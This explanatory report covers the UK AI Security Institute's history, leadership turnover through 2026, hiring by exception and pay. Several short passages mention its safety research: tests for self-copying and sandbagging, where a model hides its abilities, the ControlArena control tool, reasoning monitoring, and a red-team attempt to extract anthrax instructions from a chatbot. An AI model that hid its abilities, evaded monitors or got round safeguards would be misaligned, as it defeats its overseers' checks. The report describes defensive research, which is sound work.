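# Leadership, staffing and budget of the UK AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the AI Security Institute)

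## How the institute was set up and who first led it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the UK government that studies the most advanced AI systems and their risks. Its staff test leading models before and after release, research ways to make them safer, and report their findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries. Its listed research subjects include AI's usefulness to cyber attackers, the strength of companies' safeguards on their models, and the chance that AI systems could evade human control. The institute has no power to stop a release. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), said that it was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies give the institute access to unreleased models under voluntary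 pledges.

### From taskforce to institute

On 29 March 2023 the government announced an expert taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and on 24 April it committed an initial £100 million. Besides safety, ministers in April wanted "sovereign capabilities" and wider adoption of safe models, according to the timeline in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In June Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, and safety research became the priority. On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

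Sunak announced the institute on 26 October and launched it on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's research team became its core. Policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the other two parts of the taskforce's mission, which were finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The taskforce had gone from a body with an industrial purpose to a safety laboratory in seven months. The House of Lords committee thought the government's attention had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

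The second change of name came under a Labour government. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In that day's government announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

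That is mostly right, but the 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to evaluate, so the new remit was formally narrower. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias. He also retained the older concern about loss of control, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

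### A part of the ministry

The government set up the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), without a founding statute. In a February 2024 letter, the department placed it alongside the new AI Policy Directorate (DSIT, 2024). The institute was itself organised like a directorate, which is a division of a ministry led by a civil servant with the title of director.

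In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which preceded the institute, described itself as "functionally a part" of DSIT. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, was the accounting officer and so answered for the use of public money, while ministers answered to Parliament. Spending went through DSIT's annual accounts under the usual Treasury controls. Appointees had to follow the department's rules on conflicts of interest and the government's rules on jobs taken after leaving. An independent agency would normally have had its own accounting officer and a board with its own duties.

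Closeness to ministers helps a body whose findings are meant to inform policy, and the founding paper argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because these need very sensitive knowledge. But it also lets ministers reshape the institute at will. The government told a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, as Radmore reported in *Government responds on governance of AI*. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began his reply with the government's view that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A year later the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026.

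### The posts at the top

The institute names its senior posts but does not publish their duties, so the holders' actions are the main evidence of how the work was divided.

The chair is an outside appointee. As chair, Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, wrote the public progress reports and led the search for researchers, while keeping a business career. The director runs the civil service side. In November 2023 the government promised to begin a search for a chief executive, but a year after the summit Ilott, as director, and Leung, as chief technology officer, signed *Our First Year*, the institute's review of its work. The director had in effect become the day-to-day head. The chief technology officer holds the senior technical post beside the director. The research directors lead the science, and at least one has a defined field. One of them later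 received the title of chief scientist.

Hogarth had direct access to the prime minister, but formal responsibility for the money lay with the permanent secretary and, in Parliament, with DSIT's ministers.

| Founding leader | Post | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | From 12 June 2023, announced 18 June |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Announced 7 September 2023 |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Announced 7 September 2023 |
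| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Joined October 2023, appointment to this post announced May 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Announced 5 February 2024, joined April 2024 |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Announced 5 February 2024 |

### The founding leaders

Michelle Donelan, technology secretary for most of this period, recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar in April 2023, before Hogarth arrived, and he paused a PhD to join DSIT. When Hogarth started there in June, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field, was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. As Donelan's adviser on AI policy, he helped Hogarth with the first hiring that summer, and Hogarth credited him with influencing many of the government's early investments in AI safety. He left in 2024. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI,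 worked on the same project from Downing Street.

Ian Hogarth founded the concert-listings start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He had also published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth's main work was building the research team. He began with a public appeal for AI specialists, which a reader shared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*.

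Oliver Ilott came from the civil service, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that he ran the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and he had also led teams on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. None of these jobs was about AI, but Hogarth wanted him for his skill at assembling teams. Ilott was responsible for the civil service organisation around the researchers.

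Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most tasks). In its second progress report, of 30 October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed her specialities as frontier AI regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future generations of models. Her doctoral thesis, at Oxford, was also on AI governance. She became chief technology officer in May 2024. Her expertise in safety protocols made her a reasonable choice for a body that tests models so that governments can decide what to do about them, although most companies would give that title to an engineer.

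Geoffrey Irving was the best-known researcher on the staff. Hogarth (2024) writes in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that a potential recruit doubted in July 2023 that the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Before joining the institute, Irving co-led a team at Google Brain that taught neural networks to prove theorems, then led OpenAI's Reflection team, which worked on safety and the alignment of language models, and then the Scalable Alignment team at Google DeepMind. He is associated with "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them.

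Yarin Gal, head of Oxford University's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, was named the first research director when the taskforce was eleven weeks old, and he kept his associate professorship. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, came to lead research on societal impacts, including how dealing with AI systems affects people.

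Rumman Chowdhury was responsible for Summerfield's subject before him. The head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence and formerly of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, she had joined in October 2023 to work on evaluating social harms. The institute's first departures came within three months of its launch. By February 2024 Chowdhury and the institute had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", in Hogarth's words, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. David Krueger, a Cambridge assistant professor who had helped to scope the research programme before the summit, returned to academic work at the same time.

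### The advisory board

The taskforce announced the first seven members of its advisory board in September 2023, and the board moved to the institute in November. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, formerly head of language model alignment at OpenAI, were the AI researchers. Three members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, represented users of AI. Matt Clifford, an investor and one of Sunak's representatives for the summit, was vice-chair.

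The board had only an advisory role. Bengio also had a more substantial role chairing the international scientific report on AI safety, which the summit had commissioned and for which the institute provided the secretariat. In February 2024, the House of Lords committee asked for a wider range of advisers, including ethicists and social scientists.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later wrote to the government to express concern that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder.

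### Hogarth's investments

A similar question had come up in 2023 about the chair, Hogarth, who had invested in companies in the field he was about to oversee for the government. The announcement of his appointment included a promise that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for such models, but it did not name the companies or set a date.

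The House of Lords committee raised this with Hogarth in public and with DSIT's permanent secretary in private. It found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the government's later change of policy, and it acknowledged that he was losing money by serving. But it complained that the public had too little information on the measures and no deadline by which to expect them. It recommended requiring people in such posts to confirm publicly, within six months of appointment, that the measures were complete.

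The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, updated in February 2025, gives the fullest account of those interests. Four of his holdings fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at a price fixed as of June 2023, so he gained nothing from what happened to the companies after he took office. The department records an arrangement under which he will receive no personal gain from Stability AI, which is weaker than a sale. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and to share no inside information. He stayed at Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope.

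He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department had judged outside the scope. That was prudent, since the second progress report lists Faculty among the taskforce's partners. Together, the measures dealt with the direct conflicts, but their weakness was that outsiders could check little at the time.

### A start-up inside government

Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government" in September 2023, and the institute still describes itself in much the same way. The comparison fits the institute's pace. The team grew from one frontier AI researcher at DSIT in June 2023 to 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That month it also made Inspect, its software for testing models, available to anyone and announced an office in San Francisco. Hogarth wrote the progress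 reports in the style of the updates that start-ups send to investors.

The chosen measure of success, the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, was also typical of a start-up. It rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. Such a total rises with every hire, but it does not measure how much of the working week a professor with another job gives to the institute, or how long anyone stays.

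The start-up label fits the people less well. Hogarth came from venture capital, but Ilott came from a prime minister's private office, Gal and Summerfield from Oxford, and Leung and Irving from the governance and safety teams of large AI companies. Much of what they achieved also depended on government backing that no start-up has. The companies promised the government access to their models, and Sunak announced it. Downing Street released Ilott, and the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board. The first progress report emphasised speed but acknowledged that the taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". In May 2024, Hogarth mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without giving details.

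## How the leadership changed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Hogarth, Ilott, Leung, Irving and Summerfield were all still at the institute. Over the next fourteen months the institute changed director twice, and its chief technology officer and chief scientist announced they were giving up their full-time jobs. The government also broke up the ministry the institute belonged to. The leaders who explained their departures cited family or personal reasons or a move to another government job, and none publicly cited a disagreement about the institute's work.

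### August to October 2025

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, appointed Jade Leung as his AI adviser in August 2025. According to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. She remained the institute's chief technology officer and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute.

In the same month, DSIT promoted Oliver Ilott to interim director general for artificial intelligence, a rank above director. His official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, dates the appointment to August 2025, although the press did not report it until October. His new responsibilities included the institute, so he now supervised his successor.

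That successor was Adam Beaumont, who started as interim director in September. The institute confirmed his appointment a month later, after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ and had worked in government since 2007. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had also run an AI research laboratory, led during major terrorist incidents and advised on defence policy in London and Washington. His experience in Washington was timely because Britain and the United States had just promised that the institute would work more closely with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), including through staff exchanges.

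In a ministerial reshuffle at about the same time, Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute.

### The departures of Gal and Irving

Yarin Gal, the first research director, had probably left by June 2026, though the exact date is unclear. The AI Security Institute's *About* page did not list him among the institute's leaders that month, and by November its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, described him as a former research director. The institute had advertised for a *Research Director* (2025) on 27 August 2025, but it may have wanted an additional director rather than a replacement.

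Geoffrey Irving explained his departure in a May 2026 essay, *Reflections on AISI*. He wrote that he would soon move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He would continue to advise the institute, and he called his work there his favourite job to date. The institute still listed him as chief scientist in June but described him as its former chief scientist by November.

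According to the essay, about 80 per cent of Irving's technical advice at first concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 20 per cent concerned alignment, and he spread the rest across most of the research teams, concentrating on catastrophic risks.

When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical research aside to advise on policy, because the safety research he cared about seemed to need a company's scale and access to frontier models. He now calls that view "a bad take". Some research goes more smoothly inside a frontier lab, but he thinks the labs' safety teams have settled on a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent organisations could try others.

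He thinks some of the institute's work is good because it happens inside government, and some because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. If that is right, researchers can leave the civil service and still do much of the same research, which could make it harder for the institute to keep them.

Irving does not seem to have left because of bureaucracy. He writes that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased, because teams that used their freedom to produce results then got more freedom. As examples of influence, he says that in his first days he helped with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at the 2024 summit, and that the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos model later found a wide audience in the British and other governments. But he was appealing for a successor in the same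 essay, so he had a reason to present the job favourably.

### Two leaders in place of one

In June 2026 the institute advertised two top posts in the job listings *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer*. The holders would be "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, and would be jointly responsible for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation.

The chief research officer would lead on science, choosing the technical subjects, answering personally for the impact of the research and dealing directly with frontier labs and leading researchers. The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, including relations with the security agencies, international strategy and managing public money. Both would advise ministers and represent the institute to AI companies and foreign governments.

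Until then a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and research directors had shared the technical leadership. The new structure would give one scientist authority over the research and the same standing as the director. The timing was sensible because Irving was about to leave and Leung was spending part of her week in Downing Street. But the adverts did not specify what would happen to the chief technology officer and chief scientist posts, or who would decide if the two leaders disagreed. Presumably Ilott would decide, since his office was recruiting both leaders.

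The institute required its chief research officer to have a significant body of original work in frontier AI, but would accept a director with a proven ability to learn the subject quickly. It expected the director to stay for at least three years and the chief research officer, on a much higher salary, for at least one, though neither expectation was binding. One year is very short for someone meant to set a research institute's direction, and may reflect doubt that a leading researcher would commit to the government for longer.

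### A new ministry and a new team

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT that month. The institute's parent is now the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the institute's page on the government website. The institute's own website was out of date in late November and still named DSIT.

According to the UK government's fact sheet on the changes, the institute is part of the Cabinet Office. Some accounts instead place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created in the same reorganisation to house Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. They may be confusing the institute with the new AI Taskforce, which the fact sheet places in that office. The AI Taskforce is responsible for the government's overall AI strategy and is separate from the 2023 taskforce.

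In August the institute announced Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about eleven months, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

De Zoete, who had helped set up the institute as Sunak's adviser, was also Britain's co-lead negotiator for the Seoul summit in 2024, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that he had returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment at DSIT. Before working on AI he was a special adviser to a Conservative education secretary, digital director of the Vote Leave campaign and co-founder of a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. He probably became director through the competition advertised in June, since the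 dates fit.

He has also invested in over a hundred start-ups. His biography does not name them, though a short biography would not be expected to include a full declaration. The House of Lords committee's questions about Hogarth's holdings in 2023 apply to him as well.

Burnikell already worked at the institute when UKTN described him as joining it. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, says he was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and then held several leadership posts at the institute. The last of these was deputy director of the Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. He had earlier worked on the government's Covid taskforce and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes.

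Leung gave up her two main jobs at the end of September because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 23 September. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint another AI adviser to the prime minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

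The announcement described both of her old jobs as full-time, though one person could hardly have done both full-time at once. Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for her work beyond it on an AI agreement with Ukraine and on establishing AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres.

### Safety or national security

Beaumont's appointment was the most disputed of these changes. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety", in line with changes at similar institutes around the world. Transformer made the weaker claim that the appointment appeared to cement a focus on national security and would probably strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies. An institute with that focus and those ties could well still study whether people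 will be able to control advanced AI.

The turning point came before Beaumont arrived. DSIT (2025) had called the change of name a "reset" seven months earlier, and the head of GCHQ had joined the advisory board in 2023.

In December, Beaumont (2025) welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review*. Some of the achievements he listed support Hersey. He described exercises with national security partners, quoted the head of MI5 (the domestic security service), and praised the new name of the international network of institutes, which no longer included "safety".

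But much of the list is safety research. Staff had built a test for early signs that AI systems can copy themselves, and tried out ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing. They had released ControlArena, a tool for research on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned. They had begun a partnership with Google DeepMind that covered monitoring models' written reasoning. They had also run an experiment with more than 76,000 participants on how AI persuades people.

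Some of the institute's work could be called either safety or security. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of its experts try to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The exercise tested a company's safeguards and also concerned national security.

In his essay, published about eight months after Beaumont's arrival, Irving does not complain of a turn away from safety. He explains how the two kinds of work relate. Where companies agree on a threat and have defences, as with the misuse of AI for biological weapons, the institute can try to break those defences. Loss of control was harder to study because experts disagreed about the threat and no company had defences when the institute began, so its researchers simulated defences and attacked those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring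 of this kind. Irving wants governments to work on both present risks and risks that may never arise. His silence about a change of direction is weaker evidence than a complaint would have been, because he was staying on as an adviser.

The institute was still concerned about control of AI after Beaumont left. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, it warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

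Hersey was therefore right about the move towards security, but there is little evidence of a move away from safety, except that the institute had already given up its work on bias. Security may still have taken a growing share of the effort. Figures for staff and spending by subject would be a better test of that than public statements.

### The leadership at the end of 2026

The institute does not appear to have appointed a chief research officer. In October its vacancy list still included a call for expressions of interest from potential research directors. A chief research officer would have been an obvious signatory to the letter to Burnham, which dealt with the limits of safety methods, but the letter came from de Zoete and Burnikell.

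The institute's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) calls the two men its "Directors" but does not explain why there are two. Burnikell was chief strategy officer in August, and de Zoete was still "the Director" in his own biography on the day the letter came out. Director is a civil service grade as well as a job title, so most likely both men hold the grade. Burnikell may instead have taken the role alongside the director that, according to the adverts, was meant for a scientist. He has managed the research teams, but his biography mentions no research of his own.

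The institute also hasn't publicly named anyone to replace Leung as chief technology officer or Irving as chief scientist. Both can still advise, but they no longer run the research. Their work has probably fallen to the research directors and the deputy directors below them. One deputy director, Konstantin Sietzy, leads a unit that evaluates frontier models and develops ways to reduce their effects on society, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*, a speaker's biography. Sietzy previously ran the institute's talent and operations, and spent almost a decade at the consultancy McKinsey.

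Hogarth and Summerfield are probably still chair and research director. The AI Security Institute listed them in those roles in June 2026, and there have been no reports since of either leaving.

| Post | Holder in early December 2026 | Previous holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, since June 2023 (last confirmed June 2026) | None |
| Vice-chair | Jade Leung, announced 23 September 2026 | None known |
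| Director | Henry de Zoete, since August 2026 | Oliver Ilott, September 2023 to August 2025; Adam Beaumont (interim), September 2025 to August 2026 |
| Chief strategy officer | Nate Burnikell, since August 2026 | None known |
| Chief research officer | Nobody known; advertised June 2026 | None |
| Chief technology officer | Nobody known | Jade Leung, May 2024 to September 2026 |
| Chief scientist | Nobody known | Geoffrey Irving, who announced his departure in May 2026 and had left by November |
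| Research director | Chris Summerfield, announced February 2024 (last confirmed June 2026) | Yarin Gal, from September 2023, gone by June 2026; Geoffrey Irving, from April 2024, later chief scientist |

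## How the institute recruits and pays its researchers

The law requires civil service managers to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. In practice they advertise the job, consider anyone eligible who applies and judge all the candidates against the same criteria. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule. But the AI researchers the institute wanted expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission gives no source for that figure, which probably came from the institute.

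At first the AI Safety Institute recruited in the usual way, through the government's public jobs site. In January 2024 it advertised ten kinds of post there, including research scientist, head of engineering and leader of a team studying loss of control. It also invited expressions of interest from people who weren't sure where they fitted in.

In the June 2026 competition for a new director, for example, this route took about two months from the advert until the institute announced its choice. Applicants sent a CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Those shortlisted then had a fireside chat, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview. A researcher with an offer from a company might not wait two months.

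### Class approvals

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and appointments for highly specialist skills. Departments can make most temporary appointments on their own authority, and the Commission audits them afterwards.

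A department needs the Commission's advance approval for any appointment by exception at or above Pay Band 2, the senior civil service band for directors. It also needs approval to appoint someone at a lower grade if their salary reaches the minimum for that band. Many AI researchers earn that much, so the institute would have had to apply for each of them individually.

In 2024 the institute raised this problem with the Commission, and together they piloted class approvals. A class approval gives a department permission, before it has chosen the people, to make several appointments by exception under set conditions.

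DSIT first argued in a business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the jobs needed specialised AI skills the department could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission then set conditions on the types of role and on how the institute would choose people, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute could hire a small number of people within those limits without seeking approval for each one.

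In return, the institute had to report its appointments regularly, and the Commission monitored whether it met the conditions. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot and increase DSIT's allowance of exceptions. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

This account comes from the regulator that designed the scheme, and its only outside opinion is a favourable one from Leung, then one of the institute's leaders. The Commission does not give the size of the allowance or how long the institute now takes to hire someone, which is probably more than a week. According to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers who attack AI models' safeguards, candidates for a technical job in September 2026 could expect up to six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview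 and a final interview with senior leaders. Successful candidates also needed security clearance before they could start.

The pilot began in a year when appointments by exception were attracting attention. The Civil Service Commission reviewed the appointments that departments had made this way on their own authority in July and August 2024, just after the general election, and was largely satisfied. According to its annual report for 2024 to 2025, it also reviewed its own handling of exceptions and began publishing a monthly list of senior appointments made by exception.

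### The appointments of 2025

The Civil Service Commission publishes senior appointments under class approvals separately, every six months. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 has 33 entries, of which 15 are 24-month temporary appointments at the institute, all at Pay Band 2. The other 18 are secondments, mostly of lawyers to the competition regulator, so the institute was the only body on the list making temporary appointments.

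Seven of the institute's 15 appointees were engineers:

- two research engineers and a lead research engineer for societal impacts
- two software engineers, a software engineering lead and a software engineering manager

Four of the eight had research jobs, as head of alignment, research lead, senior research scientist and data scientist for societal resilience. The other four were a head of testing, a technical engagement lead, a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer.

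Six of the 15 entries are dated 24 October 2025, more than three weeks after the period ended. These are notification dates, so the institute may have made the appointments by September and reported them late.

Most of the 15 are probably on the list because of their pay, and do not have a director's responsibilities. Two are software engineers, and it would be odd for them to have the rank of director. The Commission explains that "payband" on the list can mean the person's salary, the grade of the job or both. The institute advertised its director's post in 2026 at a minimum of £100,000, which is probably about where Pay Band 2 begins, and its better-paid engineers earn more than that.

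The list also understates how often the institute appoints by exception. It leaves out anyone below the Pay Band 2 threshold, people whose names the Commission withholds for confidentiality, and people who accepted a job but never started. It cannot show what share of the institute's researchers were appointed this way.

### What the method costs

Fixed terms are the more obvious drawback. The contracts DSIT reported in April 2025 will run out by about spring 2027, and the institute will need the Commission's approval to extend any of them at this level of pay. One of the ten exceptions allows some appointees to become permanent, but it is unclear whether the institute's researchers qualify. If all of its hundred or so technical staff were on 24-month contracts and none stayed longer, the institute would have to replace about 50 people a year to stay the same size.

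The other drawback is that recruitment is less open. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said that it had helped the institute "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. That is a fair defence of the quality of the people appointed, because the interviews test it, but interviews don't help good candidates who never hear about the job.

The institute still advertises many technical jobs to the public. Its advert *Cyber Security researcher*, published some time after the name change in February 2025, included the civil service's standard promise of recruitment by "fair and open competition". The September 2026 advert for the red team omits that promise, although the institute included it in that year's adverts for its director and a human resources post. The institute may therefore have planned to fill the red team jobs by exception, in which case anyone could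 apply, but without the usual legal guarantee of a fair and open competition.

### Salaries

The institute pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a large "technical allowance", outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. The two technical adverts give the same total pay at each level:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary in the earlier advert | Base salary in September 2026 | Technical allowance in September 2026 |
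|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Between the two adverts, the institute raised base salaries and cut allowances by the same amount. New recruits got a larger pension contribution but no more take-home pay, because the employer contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. At Level 7 that contribution is now worth about £21,600 a year.

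Most of the institute's research scientists probably fall in the middle of this scale. The institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, from April 2026, offered £85,000 to £135,000. The director's post had a salary of £100,000 to £162,500, so a principal researcher at £145,000 could earn more than a new director.

Staff outside research earn much less. Early in 2026 the institute advertised for a *People Operations Lead* to run its day-to-day human resources work, at a salary of £54,415 to £64,995. Newcomers to the civil service were expected to start at the bottom of that range. The top of the range is below the lowest technical salary in the table.

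The gap with frontier labs is far wider. Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to a New York Times report in The Star. The report put the institute's £145,000 ceiling at about $195,000, roughly a tenth of what a package of $2 million a year would pay. The comparison is rough because the report does not say how many years the packages covered or how much was in shares.

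Shares can matter more than salary. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Hogarth told the same reporter that selling his Anthropic stake had been "expensive" but right.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute has brought top technical people into government despite the lower pay. Their source is the Commission's article, so they don't confirm it independently. The institute's growth is better evidence that it can recruit at these salaries, though it doesn't show how many people turned the institute down.

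### Why researchers accept lower pay

Some staff described their time at the institute to the New York Times as a "tour of duty". *Why I joined AISI*, an essay Irving wrote in his first year there, explains most fully why a researcher would leave a lab for the government.

Irving thought that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI. In his view, known methods still had important theoretical or practical problems that had to be solved before anyone could rely on them, and competition pushed companies to put speed ahead of caution. He also thought that governments that understood the risks could help companies coordinate on safer decisions.

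He also thought he would make more difference at the institute than on a company's safety team. All safety work was short of people, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially of senior researchers. He discussed the choice with many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better option.

Irving's last reason was more personal. Safety work inside a lab can also speed up AI progress. He thought the benefits often outweighed that risk, but he was uneasy relying on that argument and found it a relief to work for an organisation devoted to safety.

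Irving does not discuss his salary, and he ends by inviting readers to apply, so the essay is partly an advertisement. As a senior researcher with ten years in the field, he could probably afford a pay cut more easily than someone starting out. His later view that independent organisations can do much of the same work weakens the case for choosing government in particular.

The institute's adverts also promise younger researchers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from commercial pressure, opportunities to publish and responsibility early in their careers. There is some evidence for the last promise. Xander Davies, who joined after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco, was leading a red team at 25.

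Davies is American. The institute says it may be able to offer technical jobs to people of any nationality, but it would not sponsor a visa for the human resources post. Being open to all nationalities gives it more candidates to choose from, which partly makes up for paying less than many of them could earn elsewhere.

### How many people work there

Published figures often confuse the institute's technical staff with its total staff. In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute had just over 30 staff in London, but the institute was reporting more than 30 technical researchers alone. Two years later, the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees, when the institute had more than 100 technical staff and was about to advertise for people to lead a staff of 200. Both outlets probably repeated the technical figure as if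 it were the total.

| Date | Technical staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | Unknown |
| February 2024 | 23 | Unknown |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Unknown |
| March 2026 | More than 100 | Unknown |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | About 200 |

The technical staff therefore more than tripled in the two years to spring 2026. DSIT (2026) gave the figure as more than 100 in its annual report for the year to March, and the same figure was on the institute's home page that month. The institute was still using this round number in June, so it is hard to tell whether the team was still growing.

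The institute now has almost as many policy, operations and other staff as researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) describes the institute's growth from "dozens to hundreds" of staff over two years, which fits a total of about 200.

By October 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising only eight openings. Several were general calls for expressions of interest, each of which could lead to more than one appointment, but the institute does not seem about to double in size again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with extra tasks such as funding research.

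### Universities and San Francisco

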